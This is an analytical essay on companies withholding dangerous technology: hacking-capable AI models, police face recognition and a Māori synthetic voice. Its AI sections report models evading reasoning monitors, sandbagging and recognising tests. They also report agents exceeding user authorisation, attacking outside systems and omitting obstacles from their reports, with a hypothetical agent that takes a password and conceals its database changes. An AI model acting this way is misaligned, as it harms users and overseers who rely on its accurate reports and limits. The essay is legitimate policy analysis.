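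Anthropic described three vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was 16 years old and was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

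These are a company's claims about its own product, but outsiders could check them. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux could see whether the flaws were real, and they fixed them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. Together with AISI's independent test of a simulated attack, this is far stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

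Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that an Anthropic blog post about the model had leaked earlier, through human error and a badly configured website. In the post, Anthropic warned of coming models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The leak shows that Anthropic wrote the warning before the launch, but it is weaker evidence of what the company privately believed, because staff wrote the post for the public.

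Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven partners to secure their own systems. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

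The hold was less expensive than the credits make it look, because Anthropic valued them at its own prices, which are presumably well above what it costs to run the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic was therefore selling the model to some of the world's richest companies while withholding it from everyone else. It still gave up a great deal of revenue, since it normally sells its best model to anyone. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the decision a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

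The release condition applied to all models with similar abilities, which Anthropic called "Mythos-class". Anthropic wanted customers to be able to use such models eventually, but said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before relying on them for a more capable one.

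### Whether Anthropic met its own condition

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that block dangerous requests. It also released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. ForkLog (2026) reported that the two models share an underlying architecture and differ mainly in their safeguards, and that Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5 to some biology researchers later.

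This was close to what Anthropic had said it would do. But it meant that keeping Mythos-class hacking skills away from criminals depended mostly on how well the safeguards worked.

Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met its condition, which was easy to meet because "progress" on safeguards could mean almost anything. Three days after the release, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards prompted the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. The gap suggests that Anthropic had been too confident, though it doesn't prove that the company released the model too early, since no filter stops every attack. Anthropic could have set a stricter condition, such as releasing the model only after outside experts had spent a month trying and failing to make it write a working attack.

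Access for defenders widened more slowly. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for models that block fewer requests. The programme has three levels of access and includes Mythos 5.1. Members of Project Glasswing move into one of these levels. A small security firm can now apply for tools that only invited organisations could use in April, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In April the company had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this one.

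### GPT-6 Astra and the fear of two kinds of harm

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking skills. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had publicly slowed a model's development for that reason. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, but that decision was about release, not development. OpenAI announced a wider pause on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough to continue.

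In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had concluded Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

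Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that developers had disclosed only between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts working with the model also got it to build an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page.

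OpenAI set a condition for each of its fears. Its safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and they had to catch Astra if it took harmful, unauthorised actions. The second condition applied during development as well as after release. OpenAI had recent reason to set it, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI added classifiers and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky.

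OpenAI tested Astra's own conduct on the hardest tasks from the exercise in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It placed decoys in the security systems around these tasks, and an agent could try to break into a decoy instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 48% and 0% for a similar test. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use.

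OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its full hacking capabilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to these later and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

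On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of its safeguards, which is to monitor the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade the monitors when asked to sabotage a task.

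OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade the monitors. It also had evidence that Astra needed less monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But fewer flags can mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides more, and OpenAI had just reported that Astra was better at hiding. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, argued that numbers from everyday tasks can't support a general claim that a model is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model". It is a weaker objection to the release, because that decision also relied on limiting who could use the most dangerous functions.

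### GPT-6.1 Astra and a problem no customer had caused

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Most of the details come from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*, and other outlets largely repeat that interview.

The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it was also more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. It sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

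To see why the combination is worrying, suppose someone asks an agent to fix a fault in a company's website. The agent needs access to a locked database, so it searches the company's files for a password, unlocks the database and changes some records. It then reports only that the website works again. The user has no reason to check the database, and this can happen more often as the agent gets better at getting past obstacles.

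Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, which is giving up as soon as a task becomes difficult. Training a model to persist can teach it to ignore a refusal. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI set that bar itself, tested the model and decided that it had failed.

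OpenAI had some selfish reasons to stop. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists embarrassing incidents that had recently become public, including one in which the company's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Another misbehaving model could have made all of this worse, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. But its account of why it stopped is fairly believable, because it gave up a launch planned for the following month and admitted to a fault that outsiders didn't know about.

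*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The case supports that argument, because nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the release. If its managers had considered the same test results acceptable, customers would probably have had the model in October.

### The model that replaced it

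OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. The release came a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 still had some of the problem that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests of alignment but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI seems to regard at least some of this as deception, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The company said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI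 lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

This doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard. It compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, and the new model may be a little less honest than GPT-6 but much more honest than the version OpenAI shelved. But Jain had described the standard in words, without a score that outsiders could compare with later results. They can see that one model with a reporting problem failed and another passed, but they have to trust OpenAI that the difference was large enough.

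The blogger thezvi is more pessimistic, arguing that if models increasingly recognise tests, an unchanged score means their real behaviour is getting worse. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it is in a test, and in some tests it is better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi's conclusion goes further than this evidence, because a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. But the evidence is a good reason to give the scores less weight than OpenAI does.

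OpenAI dealt with the risk of misuse more directly. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that the new model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model could break into a fully protected target or solve any of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI responded by making the models refuse more requests by default. It admits this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, and planned to offer a less restricted version only to a small, separately approved group.

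### Filters, vetting and retraining

A developer that fears misuse can restrict who uses a model and what they can ask of it, with little change to the model itself. Anthropic could release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same time because the danger depended largely on the user. A bank can use a model to find flaws in its own software, but a thief could make the same request, so it makes sense to vet some users and filter everyone else's requests.

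Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from misleading them. An honest, carefully chosen customer is just as likely to receive a false report, and may be less likely to question it. Filtering requests doesn't help either, because the request itself is harmless.

Monitoring can help, so the two fears are not entirely separate. OpenAI's monitors can stop a task when Astra appears to be doing something unauthorised, whatever the reason. Misleading reports are harder to catch, because the monitor has to detect what the model left out, and it has less to compare the report with when the model reveals less in its written reasoning. OpenAI decided that it had to change GPT-6.1 Astra itself. Engadget reports that the company kept the base model, the result of the first and longest stage of training, and planned further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Retraining can fix one fault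 and leave or create another, as the results for GPT-6.2 suggest, so a developer can't be sure when it will meet a condition of this kind.

A requirement that a model behave well is also harder to check than a requirement that its filters work. Anyone with access to the model can attack its filters, and a single success reveals a gap. Good conduct has to last over many tasks that nobody checks, and a model that recognises a test can pass it without being any more reliable.

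OpenAI could not use either kind of fix for GPT-2. Filters and vetting could not prevent misuse once the weights were public, and retraining could not have made a good text generator useless to propagandists. OpenAI could only wait to find out whether the danger was smaller than it had feared.

Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI held GPT-2 back the longest, for about nine months. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public after nine weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after announcing its first pause. Faster work on safeguards explains part of the shorter delays, and competition probably does too. But Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks at least and sometimes years. Four weeks may be enough to build and test a filter, but it gives outsiders little time to study the model or prepare for it.

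In every case the developer chose the early users and decided when to end the hold. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access, because an auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Such a board could have let testers that Anthropic had not picked try Fable 5's filters. It would need more than control over early access to judge a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal tests and the model never reached anyone outside the company.

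## Waiting for law: face recognition and synthetic faces

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to release their language models, but several American technology companies have said they wanted lawmakers to act before they sold face recognition software to the police. The software turns a photo of a face into a set of measurements and searches a database for faces with similar measurements.

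Critics of face recognition worry about wrong matches and surveillance. Consumer Reports describes research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which IBM's software misidentified the gender of almost 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. NIST, the US government's standards agency, also found uneven error rates in software that matches faces. Better accuracy would reduce wrong matches but also make the software more useful for tracking people. Engineers can't settle the dispute over surveillance, which is a good reason to ask for a law.

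### Four promises

In 2018 Google said its cloud business would not offer a general-purpose face recognition API "before working through important technology and policy questions". The statement was partly an advertisement, since it contrasted Google with "some other companies". According to IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech*, Google did not list the questions or say whether police and armed forces could ever buy the service.

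Three more companies made announcements about face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the death of George Floyd, a Black man, after a white police officer knelt on his neck. The first was IBM, which told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). CRN's *Arvind Krishna* recounts that IBM also wanted a "national dialogue" on whether the police should use the technology at all. But IBM didn't offer to return to the business after that dialogue, so its decision was closer to abandonment than to a conditional refusal.

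Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service, for one year. Amazon wrote in *We're implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the pause "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". But it committed only to a one-year pause, not to waiting until Congress passed rules. It also let organisations such as Thorn keep using Rekognition to help trafficking victims and missing children.

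Microsoft set the clearest condition, saying it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was "a strong national law grounded in human rights" (CRN, *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*). Its president, Brad Smith, said the company did not supply any US police departments at the time (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). The promise therefore affected only possible future sales.

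| Company | Product | Excluded buyers | Condition | Duration | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | General-purpose face recognition API | Everyone | Work through unnamed "technology and policy questions" | Open-ended | Offered approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities |
| IBM, 2020 | "General purpose" face recognition and analysis software | Everyone | None | No end date | Agreed to build a biometric system for the UK government |
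| Amazon, 2020 | Rekognition | Police | None, only a hope that Congress would act | One year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Its face recognition technology | US police departments | "A strong national law grounded in human rights" | Until the law passes | Condition still unmet at the end of 2025 |

### The law that did not come

When the companies made their announcements, Congress was considering a Democratic police reform bill that would limit face recognition by federal officers and ban its use with body cameras (Michigan Public, 2020). The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not. Most American police work for cities, counties or states, so a law about federal officers might not have met Microsoft's condition. Microsoft did not say in its 2020 promise what a "strong" law must contain, but Brad Smith had made detailed proposals in a 2018 post, *Facial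 recognition: It's time for action*. He wanted independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a rule that police should usually need a court order to track a particular person over time.

By December 2025 Congress still had not passed a national law on police use of face recognition. Several states and dozens of cities had tried to restrict it, according to an AP report carried by Sentinel Colorado, but the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. The European Union had banned real-time face scanning by police in public, with exceptions for serious crimes. British police were using it widely and had made 1,300 arrests with it in two years.

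A legislature may never meet a company's condition. If Microsoft waits forever, people who think the police should never have face recognition lose nothing, but people who think it could find missing children under the right rules get neither the rules nor the product. The company is also under growing pressure to give up, because its rivals keep selling and it has no way to make progress under its condition.

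On 18 May 2021, Amazon indefinitely extended its one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition. The ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group, approved, saying that the threats from police face recognition had not changed. The extension made Amazon's refusal stronger but also vaguer, because it no longer had an end date.

In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometric system for the British government, whose functions would include matching faces for immigration officials and police. IBM replied that the system could not process video, was not for mass surveillance and was consistent with its 2020 commitment. That is a fair reading of the commitment, which covered "general purpose" face recognition, because a system built for one customer is arguably not general purpose. But few people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving the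 face recognition business would have expected the contract.

Amazon had a similar dispute in 2024, when the news site FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to search images and video for content such as weapons and nudity. Amazon replied that its moratorium applied to police use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that nothing showed the FBI had broken it. Amazon may well be right, since Rekognition can do many things besides compare faces, but outsiders can't check because they can't see which features the FBI uses.

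### Other buyers and other sellers

Each exclusion applies only to some buyers. Microsoft's promise covered police departments in the United States, so it did not rule out sales to foreign police, private security firms or a US immigration agency. Amazon's covered the police but not a shop that wants to spot suspected thieves and report them to the police. A narrow exclusion can be reasonable, because a charity looking for missing children poses less danger than a police force scanning a protest. But a company that refuses to sell to one customer for fear of surveillance should explain why it is willing to sell to another that could carry out the same surveillance.

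Police can also buy face recognition from other companies. In Canada, Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition* describes a contract with NEC, whose software hundreds of law enforcement agencies use. Ottawa's police board voted in June 2026 to join a shared network that runs on Idemia software, at a cost of about CA$1.26 million over five years, according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026).

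In 2020, Brad Smith warned in Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police* that if all the responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to take a stand", the country and its Black citizens might be no better off. He concluded that Congress had to act. His argument is sound, but it means that Microsoft's refusal could do little on its own to protect people from police face recognition.

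### A talking face from one photograph

Microsoft Research set a similar condition in April 2024 for VASA-1, a system that turns a photograph and a voice recording into a realistic video of the person talking. A fraudster could use it to impersonate someone, for example by taking a finance director's photo from a company's website and making a video in which the director asks for a payment.

Microsoft refused to release a demonstration, API, product or further technical details of its video deepfake tool until it was "certain that the technology will be used responsibly and in accordance with proper regulations", as Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* reported. The refusal applies to every buyer, which avoids the gaps in Microsoft's promise about the police. It also covers technical details that would help another laboratory copy the system.

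This condition is much harder to meet, however, because nobody can be certain how millions of strangers will use a product, and Microsoft did not say which country's regulations it meant or what would make them "proper". Read literally, the condition means Microsoft would never release VASA-1. In practice, Microsoft would decide when it was certain enough, so the condition commits the company to less than it seems to.

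Biometric Update reported a criticism that making such a tool and then warning against deepfakes is like inventing dynamite and then saying it could blow things up. This is a little unfair, since researchers can't always tell how good a method will be until they try it, and publishing the result warns people what is possible. A better objection is that Microsoft was not alone. The Stack noted that numerous companies were already using AI-generated avatars, some to interview job applicants. Many of those avatars may be less convincing than VASA-1's, but they could still be good enough for fraud.

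### Axon and its ethics board

Axon, which makes the Taser and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras, got its conditions from outside advisers. In 2018 it set up an ethics board with members from fields such as computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. The board could advise Axon but could not approve or block a product.

That April, civil rights groups urged the board to treat some products as "categorically unethical", above all cameras that recognise faces in live video. Their letter, published by the digital rights group EFF (2018), asked for a permanent, unconditional refusal. Most of the civil rights and racial justice advocates Axon had invited to join the board declined.

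The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that face recognition was still too unreliable for police to use ethically on body cameras. The board said no one should deploy it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. Once it met those conditions, the board would consider whether its use on body cameras could ever be right.

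The board also set conditions that engineering alone could not meet. It said that companies should have evidence of a benefit before they develop a product, and that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. It called for legislation because it did not think companies could fully regulate themselves.

The board distrusted claims that a system is "99% accurate", because accuracy depends on lighting, distance and movement, and because a single figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed matches. Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 people, ten of whom are on a wanted list. The software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It classifies about 99.9% of people correctly, but it produces about ten false alarms and only nine correct alerts. An officer who trusted these alerts would stop the wrong person more than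 half the time. Axon could reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but the software would then miss more wanted people.

Axon took its ethics board's advice. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said in AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", but that its researchers would keep studying the technology. *Axon AI Ethics Board*, by the Policing Project, which ran the board's meetings, says Axon agreed "given the current state of the technology". Axon did not name a test result that would end the pause or promise to wait for a law. But the board had published its reasons, so the public could compare Axon's later conduct with them.

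In 2022 the board's chair, Barry Friedman, and seven other members resigned over Axon's plans for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon lost many of the people best placed to judge whether it had met the 2019 conditions.

### The trial in Edmonton

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. The cameras looked for roughly 7,000 people. Police had flagged 6,341 of them for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and the other 724 had at least one serious warrant. Officers were not told of matches during the trial. Trained staff reviewed possible matches later, so a false match could not lead straight to a confrontation.

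In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Rick Smith (2025) said Axon had changed course because the software had become much more accurate, the rules for overseeing it were clearer, and police wanted it. He cited polls in which 78% of American adults thought face recognition could help find missing people and 74% thought it could solve crimes faster. He also insisted that the work was field research, not a product launch, and that Axon would choose settings that made false matches very rare even if the cameras missed some people on the list.

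The claim about accuracy is plausible but doesn't fully answer the board. Axon told AP that distance, lighting and angle affect all face recognition systems and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had asked for equal performance across races, so by Axon's own account, a moving camera in the street probably did not meet that condition. The polls are even weaker support, because a person can believe that face recognition finds missing children and still not want a police officer's camera to scan everyone who walks past.

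Axon's best defence is that somebody has to test the software outdoors, because laboratory tests can't show how a body camera performs in an Edmonton winter. The board itself had insisted on judging the technology under real conditions. Friedman partly accepts this. He told AP that "a pilot is a great idea", but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He repeated the conditions his board had set six years earlier: Axon should publish its evaluations and show evidence of a benefit, and neither police agencies nor vendors should make such a decision without local legislators.

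Edmonton's trial had little public oversight. The police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and did not object. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment only on 2 December, the day the police and Axon announced the trial. Her office said it had not approved the trial, while the police said they only had to submit the assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the commission's chair disputed. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called the trial probably the riskiest surveillance program of its kind she had seen in Canada.

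Axon had declined to name the supplier of the face recognition software, but by April 2026 it was publicly known to be Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. In Edmonton, a fault had stopped the matching for a week. The commission's chair said he expected a report from the police before they took any further action.

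Competition doesn't explain Axon's return very well. In 2019, Rick Smith pointed out that rivals such as Motorola already sold face recognition to police, as Quartz's *Axon, the maker of police body cams, won't pursue facial recognition* reported. But Motorola told AP in 2025 that it had deliberately kept its body cameras from identifying people by face, although it could add the feature and might do so later. Axon was therefore moving ahead of its closest competitor, and if Axon sells the feature, Motorola will have a stronger reason to follow.

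### What a refusal can still achieve

Microsoft had been asking for a federal law on face recognition since 2018, and giving up sales to the police in 2020 didn't get it one. Supporters had hoped that the 2020 refusals would push Congress to act, and The Next Web's *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) made that case. The reasoning is sensible, because a company that can't sell until a law passes has a reason to lobby for one, and lawmakers may find it easier to restrict a product when its makers say it needs restricting.

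Pressure on the companies seems to have worked better. The digital rights group Access Now, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, said Amazon's decision followed years of demands from campaigners and investors. Amazon's shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition two weeks before the moratorium. San Francisco had banned police use of face recognition in 2019, before the June 2020 announcements.

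The stronger argument is that a refusal gives people time to decide. Axon supplies so many police forces that adding face matching in 2019 could have made it a standard feature before most cities had discussed it. A city that later wanted to ban it would then have had to take away a tool its officers relied on. Axon's pause prevented this for six years, though police could still buy other face recognition systems.

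A company also has good reason to prefer a law to its own rules. Voters can replace the politicians who make a bad law, and a law applies to every seller, including those that would never make a promise. But a company that wants to start selling may be satisfied with a weak law. Microsoft could have guarded against this by including its 2018 proposals in its 2020 promise, so that outsiders could check any new law against them. Or it could have acted on its own concerns without waiting for Congress, as it did when it retired software that guessed people's emotions and as Facebook did when it deleted its users' face templates.

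Amazon's fixed term had the advantage of requiring the company to say publicly after a year whether it would start selling to the police again, whereas Microsoft's condition let it wait indefinitely without explaining itself. A company could combine the two approaches by naming the law it wants and reporting on a set date each year whether it is still waiting.

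## Waiting for a community's authority: Indigenous language technology

Some developers of language technology wait for permission from the people whose language their system has learned, rather than for safeguards or a law. Two of the clearest cases come from New Zealand, where about 4.3% of the population speaks te reo Māori, the Māori language, fluently. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes the language's rapid decline between 1900 and 1950 and more than 150 years of deliberate attempts to take it from its people. This history helps explain why many Māori don't want to leave the language's future to outside institutions, including technology companies.

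### Data sovereignty and guardianship

Data sovereignty is a people's authority over data about them or drawn from them, including its use in AI. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) connects the idea to Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control traditional knowledge, oral traditions and literatures. The declaration is not a binding treaty, so a community can't rely on it alone to stop a company.

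First Nations in Canada use four principles known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). A First Nation collectively owns information about its people, controls how others collect and use it, can access it wherever it is held, and physically holds it, for instance on its own servers. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to complement the open data movement's rules for making data easy to find and reuse, which don't address who gains from it. Possession is probably the hardest of these principles for an AI developer to meet, because most developers rent computers from large foreign companies.

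The Māori concept closest to this is kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, from *tiaki*, to guard or care for. Unlike an owner, who can sell or destroy a thing, a guardian (*kaitiaki*) looks after it for people not yet born. On this view, a speaker who sells recordings of her voice is selling something that is partly other people's. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that the technologist Amber Craig likewise wants Māori to steward data rather than own it, and to keep it in Māori hands.

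In November 2026 Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data specialist, presented a specification that turns these ideas into 80 mandatory requirements for developers. The specification sorts Māori data into three classes, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). Developers may put *noa* data into an AI system, must consult its guardians before using *tapu* data, and must keep *rāhui* data offline. A developer can therefore find out before it starts whether it needs permission. The specification also lets a community withdraw its data from a system that is biased against Māori. This will be difficult once a developer has trained a model, because deleting the data doesn't undo its effect on the model.

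### The Waikato voice

Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and Kingsley Eng, then his master's student, built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, had already made a good one, but it spoke a northern dialect. The University of Waikato's project outline, *A new reo Māori AI Voice*, asked what would happen if the iwi (tribes) of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own voice.

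The difference between Māori dialects is easy to hear. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) gives the example of *whakarongo*, "to listen", which is *hakarongo* in the Ngāpuhi dialect and *whakaroko* in the Ngāi Tahu dialect.

Google paid for much of the work with a gift that Keegan had not asked for and at first suspected was a hoax. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) calls the gift substantial but doesn't give the amount. Winkless's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) reports that Google attached no conditions and claimed no ownership.

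The money allowed Keegan to pay Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, who agreed to be the voice. She read passages from books, then a list of words and sentences. Keegan's brother Peter, an expert in Māori linguistics, had chosen them so that the list included very rare words. After cleaning the recordings, the team had 7 hours and 45 minutes of audio, although developers usually want hundreds of hours.

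With so little audio, the model could easily have learned the wrong sounds, and in Māori a small error can change the meaning. *Keke* is a cake, *kēkē* is an armpit and *kekē* means to creak; the words differ only in vowel length. Eng tried training the model on letters and then on phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words. Phonemes worked far better because the model started with pronunciation rules it would otherwise have had to learn from the recordings. He also compared three open-source designs and chose Piper, which can run offline on a local computer.

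The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, or about one word in 15. Researchers usually measure this by having software transcribe the synthetic speech and comparing the transcript with the original text, so some of the errors may be the software's. The team also played human and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, who correctly identified which were which 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, and strangers would probably have done worse.

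The voice is therefore good enough to fool people. Control of the model is important because anyone with a copy could make recordings in which Katipa appears to say things she never said.

### Ready for use but not released

In September 2025 the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months. In February 2026 *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'*, a *New Zealand Herald* story published by Te Ao Māori News, described it as "nearing public release". In May Winkless reported that the tool was ready, but that Keegan was discussing the model's guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, instead of releasing it publicly.

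Keegan probably hadn't changed his mind between February and May. The words about public release were the reporter's, and Keegan had told 1News in September 2025 that he needed to sit down with the three iwi and that the discussion was not finished. The reporter may have assumed that a nearly finished model would soon be public. Other details in the story may also be unreliable, since it describes Katipa recording about ten hours a day, which is hard to reconcile with a final total of less than eight hours.

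The talks may have continued for more than a year. Keegan was on the programme of New Zealand's first Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, but Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa's first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026) mentions neither an agreement about the voice nor its release.

This is a clear case of conditional refusal. Keegan has a working system and has said what must happen first. The three iwi decide whether it has happened, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can decide for themselves whether their conditions have been met. Keegan has given up little money, because he had no plans to sell the voice. Withholding it mainly hurts people who would like to use it.

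New Zealand law does not seem to require Keegan to wait. Winkless writes that, under ordinary intellectual property rules, the voice belongs to Katipa, while Keegan told 1News that a speaker legally gives up the right to her voice. The two statements may describe the position before and after the speaker signs an agreement. Under either account, the iwi has no say, so Keegan probably did not need the permission he is asking for.

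### Te Hiku Media's recordings

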